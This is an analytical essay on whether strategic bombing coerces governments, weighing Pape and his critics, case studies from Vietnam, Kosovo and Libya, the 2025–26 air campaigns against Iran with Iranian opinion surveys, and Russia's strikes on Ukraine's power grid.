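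The effects of bombing are also hard to separate from those of an army. On 14 May 1940, after German troops had broken through the main Dutch defences, German aircraft burned the centre of Rotterdam. The Dutch forces surrendered after Germany threatened to do the same to Utrecht. Pape rates both civilian and military vulnerability as high in this case, so his comparison cannot show which one mattered.

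Pape acknowledges that other forces contributed in many of his cases. His scale of military vulnerability measures how close a government was to losing, whether because of bombing or other forces, so the 82 percent in the table is not the success rate of bombing military targets. A better reading is that governments facing military defeat usually gave in, and that bombing sometimes helped put them in that position.

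Venable and Lukasik object to how Pape defined success. He counts Germany in 1945 as a failure because Allied troops had to fight their way to Berlin, even though bombing had made that fight much easier. He counts Iraq in 1991 as a success. According to Pape, six weeks of air attack killed more than 30,000 Iraqi soldiers and led another 100,000 to desert. Iraq then accepted a Soviet plan for leaving Kuwait, but the American-led coalition rejected its terms and drove the Iraqi army out by force. Anyone who considers that fighting to a finish would count Iraq as a failure too.

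Their objection means that Pape's book is a poor guide to how useful bombers are in a war that an army is going to finish anyway, but it does not show that he is wrong about coercion. Venable and Lukasik also point out that Pape ends up recommending air attacks on armies in the field, which are not strategic bombing. In separate work, Venable complains that scholars cannot agree on what strategic attack means. Under one common definition, almost any strike near a political or economic centre qualifies.

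Other critics think Pape's categories leave too much out. John Warden, a retired US Air Force colonel and the leading advocate of decapitation, argued that Pape gave too little credit to attacks on leaders and that many wars are about more than territory. The defence analyst Barry Watts thought the theory too mechanical for war, which is prone to chance and confusion. Warden's point about territory seems the more serious objection, because Pape measured military vulnerability by the prospect of losing territory. That scale is much harder to apply when the attacker wants, say, an end to support for terrorism.

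### What Horowitz and Reiter found

*When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter, 2001) extended the comparison to 1999 and counted 53 attempts at coercion, of which 19 (36 percent) succeeded. Reason's *Why Bombing Syria Isn't Likely to Work* later used that success rate to argue against American air strikes on Syria.

Their method was a probit model, which estimates how several factors together affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form, it looks like this:

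P(success) = Φ(a + b₁·M + b₂·C + b₃·D + b₄·L)

M is the target's military vulnerability, C is its civilian vulnerability, D is its type of government, and L is whether the attacker demanded a change of leadership. The function Φ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Each b shows whether a factor raises or lowers the chance of success when the others stay the same. This helps separate effects that a simple table would mix together, because leaders who are losing a war often also have badly bombed cities.

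Horowitz and Reiter found that coercion was more likely to work when the target's military was more vulnerable. Civilian vulnerability had no effect, and neither did the target's type of government. This does not support the idea that bombing works better on democracies because voters can punish their leaders. Ash similarly concluded that civilians held up about as well in democracies as in dictatorships.

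Demanding a change of leadership, rather than a change of policy, made an air campaign less likely to succeed.

Their results add only so much to Pape's. Pape also covered most of the period they studied, so the two studies rely on many of the same wars. And with only 53 cases, a real effect could go undetected. In Pape's data, governments gave in to conventional coercion in four of the twelve cases with high civilian vulnerability. If those twelve were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 10 and 65 percent. The evidence rules out Douhet's claim that hurting civilians reliably makes governments surrender, but it leaves room for a modest effect.

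### Threats that worked before any bombing

A government that would give in to bombing has good reason to do so before the bombing starts. In March 1939 Hermann Göring told the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, that the German air force would destroy Prague. Within hours, Hácha signed a document placing his people under German protection. Pape's list does not include this episode. Germany had also taken Czechoslovakia's border defences the previous autumn and was sending in troops, so the threat to Prague was not the only pressure on Hácha.

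If easily frightened governments give in before they are bombed, those that are bombed will be unusually determined, and bombing will look less effective than the threat of it. Pape includes a few threats that never became campaigns, such as Germany's threat to Britain and France during the Munich crisis of 1938. But his other rules for choosing cases also affect the results. He left out British air policing in the Middle East partly because the demands were trivial. In 1934, for example, British aircraft bombed Quteibi tribesmen in Aden to make them pay a fine of 500 dollars and surrender some men who had raided a caravan. Leaving out such small demands removes likely successes. He also left out vague threats, and he warns that this may make threats against civilians look more effective than they are, since vague threats are often not believed.

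These biases do not cancel out neatly, and they matter most when comparing punishment with denial. A government can imagine its cities burning before a war starts, but it may not believe that its army will lose until the army is losing. If so, the successes missing from the data are more likely to come from threats of punishment than from threats of denial. This is probably the best statistical argument against Pape, but it applies only to threats and gives little support to bombing cities once a war is under way.

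Attackers' choices can also distort the comparison. Good Authority's *The U.S. just bombed 3 sites in Syria* describes research on the kinds of crisis in which states choose air strikes over other tools. If governments tend to prefer air strikes when they care too little to send troops, some campaigns will fail because the target notices how little they care.

Later researchers have assembled data that can address these problems. Allen and Martinez Machain (2019), in *Understanding the impact of air power*, cover both the decision to use air power and its results in interstate wars from 1914 to 2003. *Command of the skies* (2020) uses aircraft counts from 1973 to 2013 to estimate which side in a dispute would control the air, and finds that this affects coercive behaviour.

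*Time Bombs* examines how bombing campaigns end. It treats success and failure as competing outcomes, so a campaign that the attacker abandons counts as a failure rather than as a success that hasn't happened yet. Having a democracy on either side made a difference, whereas Horowitz and Reiter found that the target's type of government did not affect success. Both results can be true, because a democracy may affect how long a campaign lasts without making the target more likely to yield. None of these datasets covers the wars of the 2020s.

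### North Vietnam, 1965–68 and 1972

The United States bombed North Vietnam in two periods, with different results. From 1965 to 1968, President Lyndon Johnson used Operation Rolling Thunder to try to make the North stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam. American aircraft attacked military and industrial targets from the border to the outskirts of Hanoi and Haiphong, the main northern cities, but the North did not give in.

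In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam invaded South Vietnam with tanks and artillery. President Richard Nixon responded with Operation Linebacker, a bombing campaign against the North that lasted until October. In December he ordered Linebacker II, eleven days of heavier raids around Hanoi and Haiphong. North Vietnam signed a ceasefire in Paris in January 1973.

Pape uses the contrast to rule out other explanations. The North Vietnamese were as determined in 1972 as before, and American determination had weakened. American aircraft attacked nearly the same military targets in both periods. Punishment had not increased either, since the 1972 campaigns killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage than Rolling Thunder.

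In terms of Pape's decision rule, bombing could reduce the North's chance of success more in 1972 than in 1965 because the North had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion. Destroying a bridge or a fuel depot in the North did little to hinder guerrillas, but an invading army needed fuel and ammunition every day. The strategic studies scholar M. L. R. Smith recounts in *Regime Change from the Sky* (2026) that the air attacks disrupted supplies and weakened the armoured assaults, which gave the South Vietnamese army time to recover.

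Comparing the two periods does not isolate the effect of bombing, however, because other things had also changed. By 1972 the United States had improved its relations with China and the Soviet Union, which supplied the North, and had mined Haiphong harbour. It was also asking for less. John Negroponte, an aide at the negotiations, joked that the Americans had bombed the North into accepting American concessions. Johnson's government had wanted the North to leave the South alone, whereas Nixon's was prepared to let northern troops stay there after a ceasefire and to take its own troops home.

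North Vietnam had long insisted that South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, leave office before any settlement. It dropped that demand in October 1972, after its offensive had stalled. Softer American terms do not explain that timing. Most plausibly, military failure made the North ready to settle, and lower American demands gave it a deal worth accepting.

The December raids may have brought the North back to the talks after they broke down, but they did not obtain the main concessions, because the two sides had already agreed on a draft in October and the final terms differed little from it. These raids look most like punishment because bombers flew over the capital for the first time, but Venable and Lukasik note that they mostly hit military targets.

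Pape calls the 1972 American bombing of North Vietnam a modest success. The ceasefire held back the North's army for a time, but the North invaded again in 1975. The American bombers did not return, and Saigon fell within weeks.

### Why did Milosevic give up Kosovo?

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, withdraw his forces from Kosovo, a Serbian province with a mostly ethnic Albanian population. NATO did not invade and lost nobody in combat. After 78 days Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. This is the best example since 1945 for advocates of strategic bombing.

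Early in the campaign, Serbian forces in Kosovo dispersed and hid, and strikes did little to stop them driving Albanians from their homes. According to Venable and Lukasik, the expulsions accelerated once the bombing started. They see this as part of a wider problem for Pape's theory. Other armies had learned from Iraq's experience in 1991 not to gather in the open, which leaves aircraft with fewer chances to practise denial.

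NATO then increasingly attacked targets elsewhere in Serbia, including bridges, power stations and factories owned by Milosevic's associates. Venable and Lukasik credit these attacks with moving him towards a deal. Many Serbs believed that NATO was hitting civilian targets on purpose, and this convinced Milosevic that the alliance was willing to destroy the country's infrastructure. Venable and Lukasik say diplomatic and economic pressure also played a part.

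Pape doubts that the damage was bad enough. He puts the death toll at about 500 Serbian civilians, low by the standards of earlier air campaigns, and notes that attacks on new strategic targets fell sharply after NATO hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in May. The death toll is not a strong argument, because a country can lose its electricity without many people dying. The decline in new targets is better evidence, since it would have given Milosevic less reason to expect that worse was coming.

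Pape thinks Milosevic feared an invasion. NATO had widened roads in Albania, placed more than 35,000 troops on Kosovo's borders and called up reserves. Pape quotes Viktor Chernomyrdin, a former Russian prime minister acting as a mediator, warning on 8 June that NATO had a plan for a ground operation if the settlement failed. But Milosevic had accepted the main terms on 3 June, and by 8 June the argument was about how his troops would leave. NATO's members had not agreed to invade, and preparations would have taken months. Milosevic may well have worried about an invasion, but Chernomyrdin's warning is weak evidence that this is why he gave in.

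The timing fits the loss of Russian support better. Milosevic could hope to outlast NATO if its members quarrelled and Russia kept backing him. In Belgrade on 2 June, Chernomyrdin and the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, presented terms that Russia had agreed with the West. Milosevic accepted the next day. This resembles denial, although the strategy that failed was diplomatic rather than military.

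Russia's change of position cannot fully explain why Milosevic gave in, because losing an ally matters much more to a country under attack. Milosevic also got better terms than NATO had offered before the war. The earlier proposal would have let NATO troops move freely throughout Yugoslavia and called for a decision on Kosovo's future after three years. The June settlement dropped both conditions and put Kosovo under the United Nations, but still treated the province as part of Yugoslavia.

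The explanations are hard to separate because most of them rely on events in the same few weeks. In *Bombing to Bargain?*, Allen and Vincent (2011) try to connect the air strikes with the course of the negotiations, which is more promising than looking for one decisive target. The political scientists Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman criticised Pape for neglecting how strategic bombing can reinforce other kinds of pressure, and Kosovo supports their criticism. The bombing made it harder for Milosevic to hold out, and the diplomacy left him little reason to expect a better deal if he did.

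### Has air power alone ever brought down a government?

Milosevic conceded Kosovo but stayed in office. He lost power in October 2000, sixteen months after the bombing ended, when huge crowds protested his attempt to stay on after losing an election. Smith thinks the air war contributed to his fall but did not determine it.

Sceptics often say that no government has ever fallen to air power alone. In March 2026 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he had stayed out of the attack on Iran because his government did not believe in "regime change from the skies". In *The Air Power Illusion*, an essay on the same war, Pape claims that bombing alone has not brought down any regime in modern history.

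Pape argues that governments collapse when generals, security chiefs and other insiders desert the ruler, which they will do only if they think that he can no longer protect them and that somebody else can. Bombing may convince them that the ruler can't protect them, but an air force with no troops on the ground can't offer them safety. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States struck nearly 250 targets connected with Saddam Hussein's regime, including bunkers and the headquarters of his security services. No senior group deserted him, and the Republican Guard, his elite force, held together.

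Libya in 2011 is the hardest case for the claim. Muammar Gaddafi's troops were close to crushing a rebellion when the United Nations authorised air strikes to protect civilians and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Western aircraft began attacking on 19 March and stopped his columns outside Benghazi, the rebels' main city. Over seven months, the bombing weakened his forces and made it hard for them to move, while rebel militias advanced. The rebels took Tripoli in August. In October, aircraft struck Gaddafi's convoy as he fled the town of Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

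NATO brought down Libya's government in 2011 without sending an army, but Smith describes air power as an accelerant in a civil war that was already under way. The rebels would probably have lost without the bombing, though it may not have been sufficient, since the rebels had to take the capital themselves.

Other possible counterexamples also involved forces on the ground.

| Case | Ground forces | Fate of the government |
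|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1943 | Allied armies had landed in Sicily | The king dismissed Mussolini six days after the first big air raid on Rome |
| Japan, 1945 | Soviet troops had invaded Manchuria, and an American invasion was in preparation | It surrendered, but the emperor and much of the bureaucracy stayed |
| Serbia, 1999 | Albanian guerrillas in Kosovo, NATO troops on the border | It conceded, and Milosevic lost power sixteen months later |
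| Afghanistan, 2001 | The Northern Alliance, with American special forces | The Taliban fell within weeks and returned in 2021 |
| Libya, 2011 | Rebel militias | It fell, and rival authorities divided the country |

If "alone" means that nothing else was putting pressure on the government, the claim is almost impossible to refute, because governments under sustained air attack usually also have enemies on the ground or at home, and a sceptic can always attribute the outcome to them. If it means that the attacker did not send its own army, the claim is false. Libya is a clear counterexample, and Afghanistan comes close, since the few Americans on the ground mainly directed air strikes for local troops.

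Whether a case counts as a success also depends on what "regime change" means. If it means removing the ruler and his circle, Libya qualifies, because Gaddafi's rule ended. Smith argues that a regime also consists of institutions, patronage and the groups that support it. By that standard, Japan's regime changed only in part, and that took an occupation. If the attacker also wants a stable replacement that suits it, Libya was a failure. None of the cases in the table shows aircraft alone producing such a replacement.

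Few attackers have seriously tried to overthrow a government from the air without help on the ground, so even a perfect record of failure would prove less than it seems to. If ten such attempts had all failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 26 percent, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Horowitz and Reiter provide more useful evidence than the claim that bombing alone never overthrows a government, because they compare attempts to change the leadership with other attempts and find that they succeed less often.

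Removing a government without invading therefore depends heavily on whether someone inside the country can take the capital. Libya's rebels and the Northern Alliance both controlled territory and had armed men ready to advance. In April 2026, Smith saw no comparable force in Iran.

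## What did bombing achieve in Iran in 2025 and 2026?

The United States and Israel bombed Iran twice within nine months without sending an army either time. The historian Phillips O'Brien calls the second campaign arguably the largest since the Vietnam War. Its opening strikes killed an unpopular ruler a few weeks after huge crowds had marched against his government. In some ways, this made Iran a favourable case for regime change by bombing.

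### From the Twelve-Day War to the blockade

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and armed forces on 13 June 2025. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire two days later ended what became known as the Twelve-Day War. President Donald Trump claimed the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capability.

In September 2025 the United Nations reimposed sanctions on Iran, and by December its currency, the rial, had collapsed. Anger about prices grew into nationwide protests against the government. The security forces ended the protests early in 2026 by killing thousands of people and arresting more, according to Arab News' *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread*.

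The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader since 1989. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes.

A ceasefire on 8 April ended 39 days of bombing. Peace talks in Islamabad then failed, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran's ports. On 17 June the two presidents signed an interim agreement that lifted both blockades and allowed sixty days to negotiate a final settlement. The agreement collapsed on 8 July after new attacks on ships in the strait. American aircraft bombed Iran for almost two more weeks that month, and Trump announced further strikes on 2 August. There was another truce in August, but Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce,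 same Hormuz standoff* (2026) noted that neither of the two main diplomatic efforts since February had led to a lasting agreement.

Since then the United States has relied mainly on the blockade, with occasional clashes at sea. On 22 November Trump said he was inclined to resume bombing after the New Year if talks failed (Yeni Safak, *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal*). By 3 December American forces had turned back 163 commercial vessels (Gulf News, *Trump says US 'kicking the hell out of Iran'*), and neither side had given way.

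### What the attackers wanted and what they got

The aims of the 2026 war changed as it went on. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, an assessment from August 2026, notes that the American military's stated aims concerned Iran's missiles, navy, nuclear programme and support for armed groups abroad. Political leaders also hinted at regime change and later gave more weight to reopening the strait.

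| Aim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| End the nuclear programme | Bombs damaged the main known sites, but no inspector can check where the enriched uranium is |
| Destroy the missile force | Iran suffered heavy losses but can still hit ships and neighbouring states |
| Bring down the government | Khamenei is dead, his son rules, and Trump says he is not seeking regime change |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Many tankers get through in convoys under American protection, but Iran still threatens them |

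The strikes of June 2025 had the narrowest aim, and Just Security judges them relatively effective. They probably set back enrichment, because large plants take years to rebuild. But the United States went to war again eight months later, partly over the same programme, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim to have obliterated it. *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), a Reuters analysis in Khaleej Times, cites two Western officials who had seen or heard of intelligence reports on the uranium and said that a large part of it was probably deep inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near the Natanz nuclear complex. Finding out what bombed sites contained requires inspections on the ground, and Iran refuses to let inspectors back in while the war continues. One of the officials said that Iran now had every incentive to build a bomb in secret, to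 deter the next attack.

Iran's missile losses are hard to verify from outside, but its remaining ability to fire is clearer. According to the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, Iranian missiles and drones hit the council's member states more than 7,000 times during the war. In November Iran was still attacking tankers, and there were reports of strikes on American forces in Bahrain.

Reopening the strait is an odd war aim, because complete success would only restore the free passage that ships had before the war. Bombing alone had not reopened it by August, despite American control of the air. According to Just Security, Iran can close the strait without a large force, because a believable threat to a few ships is enough to keep many others away. Escorts seem to have achieved more than bombing. Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of oil a day in November, roughly 80 percent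 of the pre-war level, and two-thirds of it went through the strait in American-protected convoys, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. On 1 December Iran claimed that three more tankers had hit mines.

### Killing Khamenei as a test of decapitation

Unlike the 2001 strikes on the Taliban's leaders, the attack on Iran killed the country's leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first night. US Air Force doctrine, quoted in Just Security, holds that such attacks work best against an enemy led by a single charismatic, authoritarian figure who is hard to replace. Khamenei had ruled for 36 years, but much of the power lay with institutions, above all the Revolutionary Guards, the force whose job is to protect the Islamic Republic. His son Mojtaba is at least as hardline, in Just Security's view, and the Guards may have become stronger.

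The killing may also have made a deal less likely. Just Security argues that it used up the attackers' greatest leverage before any bargaining began and signaled to Iran's leaders that their regime's survival was at stake. Under Pape's decision rule, such a threat raises the benefit of resisting. The killing also removed the one person who could have ordered the other leaders to accept terms, whereas Japan in 1945 still had an emperor who could order its forces to stop. Khaleej Times cites analysts who think nobody in Tehran is now in a position to agree to a settlement. The former American diplomat Alan Eyre says that "everyone is scared of being the softest hardliner," and parliament's speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, lost political standing through his link to an earlier interim agreement.

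We can't tell from one case whether killing a leader works. Khamenei was 86, so Iran's elite had presumably thought about his succession for years, and a younger dictator with no obvious heir might be harder to replace. Just Security also points out that the shock of the first days faded because the attackers had no force ready to exploit it. Iran is therefore much weaker evidence about killing a leader just before an invasion than about killing one from the air alone.

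### Which forecasts were right?

In January 2026, while protesters were still in the streets, Clayton Swope made a cautious case for bombing in *Would Air Strikes Against Iran Work?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He accepted that air power had rarely if ever brought down a regime by itself, but thought Iran's was so weak that a "nudge" might be enough. He argued that strikes on visible signs of its authority could embolden the protesters and make the police and other front-line enforcers doubt that the regime would last. He advised against hitting infrastructure, since this would make life harder for ordinary Iranians, and he left open what would follow a collapse.

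Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, wrote as the war began that Iran would probably emerge "battered but not broken". She saw no equivalent in Iran of the Libyan rebels. She cited a study of thirty conflicts between the United States and weaker states from 1918 to 2003, in which coercion failed most often when American demands threatened the weaker state's survival. She expected Iranians to unite against the attackers, even if they despised their rulers.

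Grieco has been right about the outcome so far. Swope's proposal was not fairly tested, because the strikes came more than six weeks after he wrote, when the security forces had already cleared the streets. The attackers also ignored his advice about infrastructure. Israeli strikes knocked out part of Iran's natural gas production, and by December the country had reportedly restored only about a third of what it lost. But the strikes did test the other half of his argument. Weeks of attacks on leaders and security forces gave the enforcers plenty of reason to doubt the regime's future, and they did not desert it in large numbers. Grieco's prediction that Iranians would close ranks is harder to judge, because the surveys conflict.

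### Two surveys that disagreed

Two research groups questioned Iranians in the autumn after the Twelve-Day War. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), which has surveyed Iranians since 2014, reported its results in *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025). GAMAAN, which surveys Iranians over the internet, published *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War*. The groups did their surveys in the same weeks, so events in between cannot explain the difference in their results.

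| | CISSM | GAMAAN |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 13 September to 13 October 2025 | 24 to 28 September 2025 |
| Respondents | 1,000 adults | 30,372 literate people aged 15 or over |
| Method | Calls to random landlines | Online, through the VPN network Psiphon |
| Iran's performance in the war | 90% thought its missile attacks on Israel at least somewhat successful | 58% said it had failed to protect the people |
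| View of the authorities | About half trusted them | 44% blamed them for starting the war, and 33% blamed Israel |
| Nuclear weapons | A slim majority in favour | 36% in favour, 49% against |

Gallagher and colleagues found notable signs of a rally effect. Support for the missile program reached a record high, and almost two-thirds of people had a favourable view of President Masoud Pezeshkian, about as many as when he took office a year earlier. In GAMAAN's sample, 42 percent remembered feeling angry at the Islamic Republic during the war, compared with 30 percent who remembered feeling angry at Israel. Half thought Israel had achieved its objectives.

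CISSM chose whom to call at random, which is an advantage, but it could not reach people without a landline, who are probably younger than average. Half of those in the sample did not take part, and they may have included many people who dislike the government and see no reason to discuss it with a stranger. Those who did answer were speaking on a line that the state could connect to their home. To check whether this made them afraid to answer honestly, CISSM asked about trust in the authorities both directly and indirectly. Respondents expressed only slightly more trust when asked directly, which is some reassurance about the answers CISSM received, but not about the people who did not take part.

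GAMAAN's respondents could answer anonymously, so they had less reason to lie. But they had chosen to take part, and all had installed software to get around censorship. Many Iranians use a VPN just to reach Instagram or Telegram, so these were not only dissidents. They were still probably more critical of the government than people who use only the permitted internet. GAMAAN adjusts its results to match the population on characteristics such as age, but that does not solve the problem if elderly people with a VPN differ politically from elderly people without one. A large sample does not solve it either. If GAMAAN's method could reach 60 percent of the population, and only 15 percent of everyone else blamed the regime for the war, the national figure would be about 32 percent instead of 44.

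The truth most likely lies between the CISSM and GAMAAN results, though nobody can say where. Trends within each survey series are more informative than levels, for the same reason that the Strategic Bombing Survey trusted the differences between German towns more than the percentages. CISSM found political and economic discontent largely unchanged from the year before, while GAMAAN found that support for overthrowing the regime had risen by six points.

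The surveys also disagree less than they seem to, because their questions covered different topics. A person can be glad that the army fired back at Israel and still think the government corrupt. Three in five of CISSM's respondents said mismanagement and corruption at home hurt the economy more than sanctions did. In GAMAAN's sample, 73 percent said civilian deaths had deeply upset them. The rally after the Twelve-Day War seems to have been mostly about defending the country, and it does not seem to have made many people fonder of their rulers.

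### Iranian opinion after the 39-day war

GAMAAN surveyed Iranians again from 20 to 27 June 2026, between the interim agreement and its collapse. Through three VPN services, 31,450 people answered. GAMAAN's *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and [39-Day] War* reports that about 60 percent felt satisfaction at the weakening of the Islamic Republic during the war. Just over half said the killing of Khamenei had not saddened them, and about a quarter said it had. About 80 percent thought the government's response to the January protests was wrong.

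About 42 percent called the war military aggression against Iran, and nearly as many disagreed. About 38 percent had supported foreign military intervention both before and after the war, while 27 percent had opposed it throughout. Eight percent had turned against it, and 4 percent had come to support it. Total support therefore fell from 46 to 42 percent, a small drop after 39 days of bombing.

These figures come from the same kind of sample as GAMAAN's earlier ones and need the same caution. But even if GAMAAN's estimate is double the true number, about 17 million people felt satisfied. This does not fit well with Grieco's expectation that people would rally even around leaders they despised. It does not fit Douhet's theory well either, because people who were pleased to see their government weakened did not try to overthrow it.

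### Why did no uprising follow?

Israel had apparently hoped for a rebellion in 2025 too, since 84 percent of CISSM's respondents thought it had started the Twelve-Day War partly to set one off. Only weeks before the 2026 bombing, Iranians had shown that they were willing to protest in enormous numbers. About a quarter of GAMAAN's June sample said they had joined the January protests, a share GAMAAN equates to 14 million people. That seems high, and GAMAAN says it may include many kinds of participation over several days, but even a third of it would be more than four million.

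Fear is the most obvious reason they did not return. The government had just killed thousands of people for doing what the attackers now wanted Iranians to do. In June, respondents apparently feared their own government more than another war. Sixty percent named the survival of the regime and its repression of dissent among their main worries, while 18 percent named a return to war.

The fear was reasonable because the security forces were still intact. Air strikes can wreck a headquarters and kill a general, but protesters face policemen and militiamen with rifles, who are too numerous and too spread out to bomb. Trump encouraged Iranians to protest again in November, but the attackers had no troops who could protect them, and aircraft could not stop the security forces from shooting them.

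The opposition also lacked organisation. People who hate the government have good reason to stay at home if they think they will be alone in the street, so they need a way to find out that others are coming. The government shut down the internet during both the protests and the war. The opposition also had no agreed leader. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, was the best known, and 55 percent of those who protested in January mentioned his call to do so. But only 34 percent of respondents wanted some form of monarchy, while 28 percent wanted a republic, and most of the rest had no clear preference or wanted to keep the Islamic Republic.

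Anger at the attackers probably mattered less. It can explain why supporters of the government, and perhaps some people in the middle, stayed loyal. But while 42 percent of respondents saw the war as aggression and 60 percent were satisfied to see the regime weakened, as few as 2 percent may have held both views. If so, those who were angriest at the Americans would not have joined an uprising anyway. The bombing may have left the government's opponents too busy coping to organise, as in wartime Hannover. Some may also have hoped that the Americans would overthrow the government for them. About 30 percent of respondents thought foreign military intervention was an effective way to change the country.

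Events since the main bombing stopped also point to fear. On 22 November lorry drivers began a strike that spread to at least 30 cities by the end of the month, so some Iranians can organise on a national scale. But the drivers did not call for the government to go. *'Twenty cities, one voice'* (2026), in The National, reported that they demanded higher freight rates to match the price of tyres and diesel. Arab News likewise described scattered protests over low pay as apolitical. Complaining about the price of engine oil is much less risky for a driver than calling for the government's overthrow.

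### Lasting damage and the case for economic pressure

Supporters of the campaign can still argue that it left Iran much weaker. By O'Brien's count, the attackers had hit 13,500 targets by the April ceasefire and perhaps 15,000 after the July strikes. These included air defences, ships, missile launchers and drone factories. Replacing them would be slow and expensive in peacetime, and Iran has to do it under a blockade. If the aim was to reduce Iran's ability to fight a conventional war for some years, the bombing may well have achieved it.

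O'Brien thinks the campaign achieved nothing strategic, even with AI targeting, and that Iran is arguably in a stronger position than before. One of the European officials in Khaleej Times also thinks it strengthened Iran and concentrated power around the most hardline figures. Both judgements seem right about Iran's bargaining position but too generous to Iran about everything else. Iran has lost its leader, many of its weapons and much of its income, but it has learned that it can survive a bombing campaign and close the strait. Its attacks on the Gulf states have been a fairly effective deterrent. Those states urged Trump not to resume bombing because they expected Iran to retaliate against their oil and gas plants. He held off, partly for that reason and partly because he had been persuaded that more strikes would not change the outcome.

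The blockade may yet achieve more. The dollar bought about 1.5 million rials in March and 3 million at the end of November, according to The National's *Plunging rial deepens Iran's economic crisis as US blockade and sanctions bite* (2026). Prices in October were 88.7 percent higher than a year earlier, and Tehran has begun regular power cuts. Unlike an air raid, a blockade keeps doing harm until it is lifted. There is some evidence that it has affected Iran's leaders. In September a senior Iranian official proposed reopening the strait in return for an end to the blockade, and MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) reported that Tehran recognised the economic cost of a long confrontation.

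But a government that cannot bear a blockade can try to break it instead of giving in. Eyre, the former diplomat, thinks Iran cannot hold out and therefore expects it to escalate. On 27 November an adviser to the supreme leader ruled out reopening the strait (Shafaq News, *Tehran rules out Hormuz reopening, rejects US blockade*, 2026), and the Revolutionary Guards warned that the moment for breaking the blockade was near. Four days later Ghalibaf threatened to stop everyone else's oil exports from the Gulf if Iran could not sell its own.

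The two governments also disagree about who should move first. Iran wants the blockade lifted, its frozen assets released and its oil sales restored before it seriously discusses the nuclear programme, while the United States wants nuclear commitments from the start. Each fears that the other will take its concessions and give nothing back, and the collapse of the June agreement has given both reason to. Trump made a deal harder to reach on 1 December, when he said the United States was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape or form". He may only have been bargaining, but if he meant it, no Iranian concession would end the blockade, and Iran's leaders have little reason to make one.

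## What has prolonged bombardment achieved in Ukraine, Gaza and Yemen?

The main bombing of Iran in 2026 lasted 39 days. By contrast, Russia has been attacking Ukraine's power system for more than four years, Israel bombed Gaza for most of two years, and a Saudi-led coalition bombed Yemen for seven. These longer campaigns are a better test of whether prolonged suffering makes people give in.

### Russia's attacks on power and heating

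Russia began large-scale attacks on Ukraine's electricity system on 10 October 2022, when its army was losing ground. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that Russia has renewed them every autumn since. Power stations supply railways and arms factories as well as homes, so the attacks may serve more than one purpose. But some of the plants Russia hit in February 2026 produced only heat, according to LiFO's *Χωρίς θέρμανση και ρεύμα εν μέσω πολικού ψύχους*, which drew on BBC coverage. Cutting off heat to people's flats does little to weaken an army, so those strikes look like punishment of civilians.

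In the spring of 2024, Russia knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of what Ukraine had needed at the peak of the previous winter. In January 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country could generate about 11 gigawatts when it needed 18. One night that month, Russia launched almost 300 drones and 25 missiles, and Kyiv had its biggest power cut of the war so far, at about −12°C, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia launches another major strike on Ukraine's power grid in freezing temperatures* (2026). The following week, Zelensky said that nearly 60 percent of the capital had no electricity and about 4,000 buildings had no heat (quoted in Gamereactor's *Russian strikes leave nearly 60% of Kyiv without power amid winter cold*).

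Russia has continued its attacks on Ukraine's energy system into the current winter. Global Rift reports that strikes on the night of 13 October 2026 damaged 26 energy sites and cut off at least 600,000 people. Russia then hit energy infrastructure more than 40 times in the first three days of December, according to h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026). Engineers restored power to almost 15 million customers in November, though that figure presumably counts many homes more than once. These repairs are one reason the grid still functions, and Russia has repeatedly attacked the crews who carry them out.

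### Are Ukrainians readier to give up land?

Since May 2022 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has asked Ukrainians to choose between two statements. One is that Ukraine may give up some territory to get peace sooner and keep its independence. The other is that it should give up nothing, even if the war lasts longer and puts its independence at risk. hromadske's *Ukrainians are not ready to cede territories to end the war* reported the first results, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions in war with Russia* reported the results from 2025.

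| KIIS poll | Against any concession | Ready to give up some land |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 82% | 10% |
| February 2023 | 87% | 9% |
| December 2023 | 74% | 19% |
| February 2024 | 65% | 26% |
| May 2024 | 55% | 32% |
| Early summer 2025 | 52% | 38% |
| Autumn 2025 | 54% | 38% |
| December 2025 | 53% | 33% |

Ukrainians were hardly readier to give up land in February 2023, during the first winter of blackouts, than before the attacks on the grid began. Their readiness grew after Ukraine's counteroffensive failed in the summer of 2023, and kept growing as American military aid stalled and Russia captured the town of Avdiivka. By February 2024, 26 percent were ready to give up some land, although the attacks on the grid had been fairly light that winter. The strikes have been much heavier since 2025, but readiness has not increased further.

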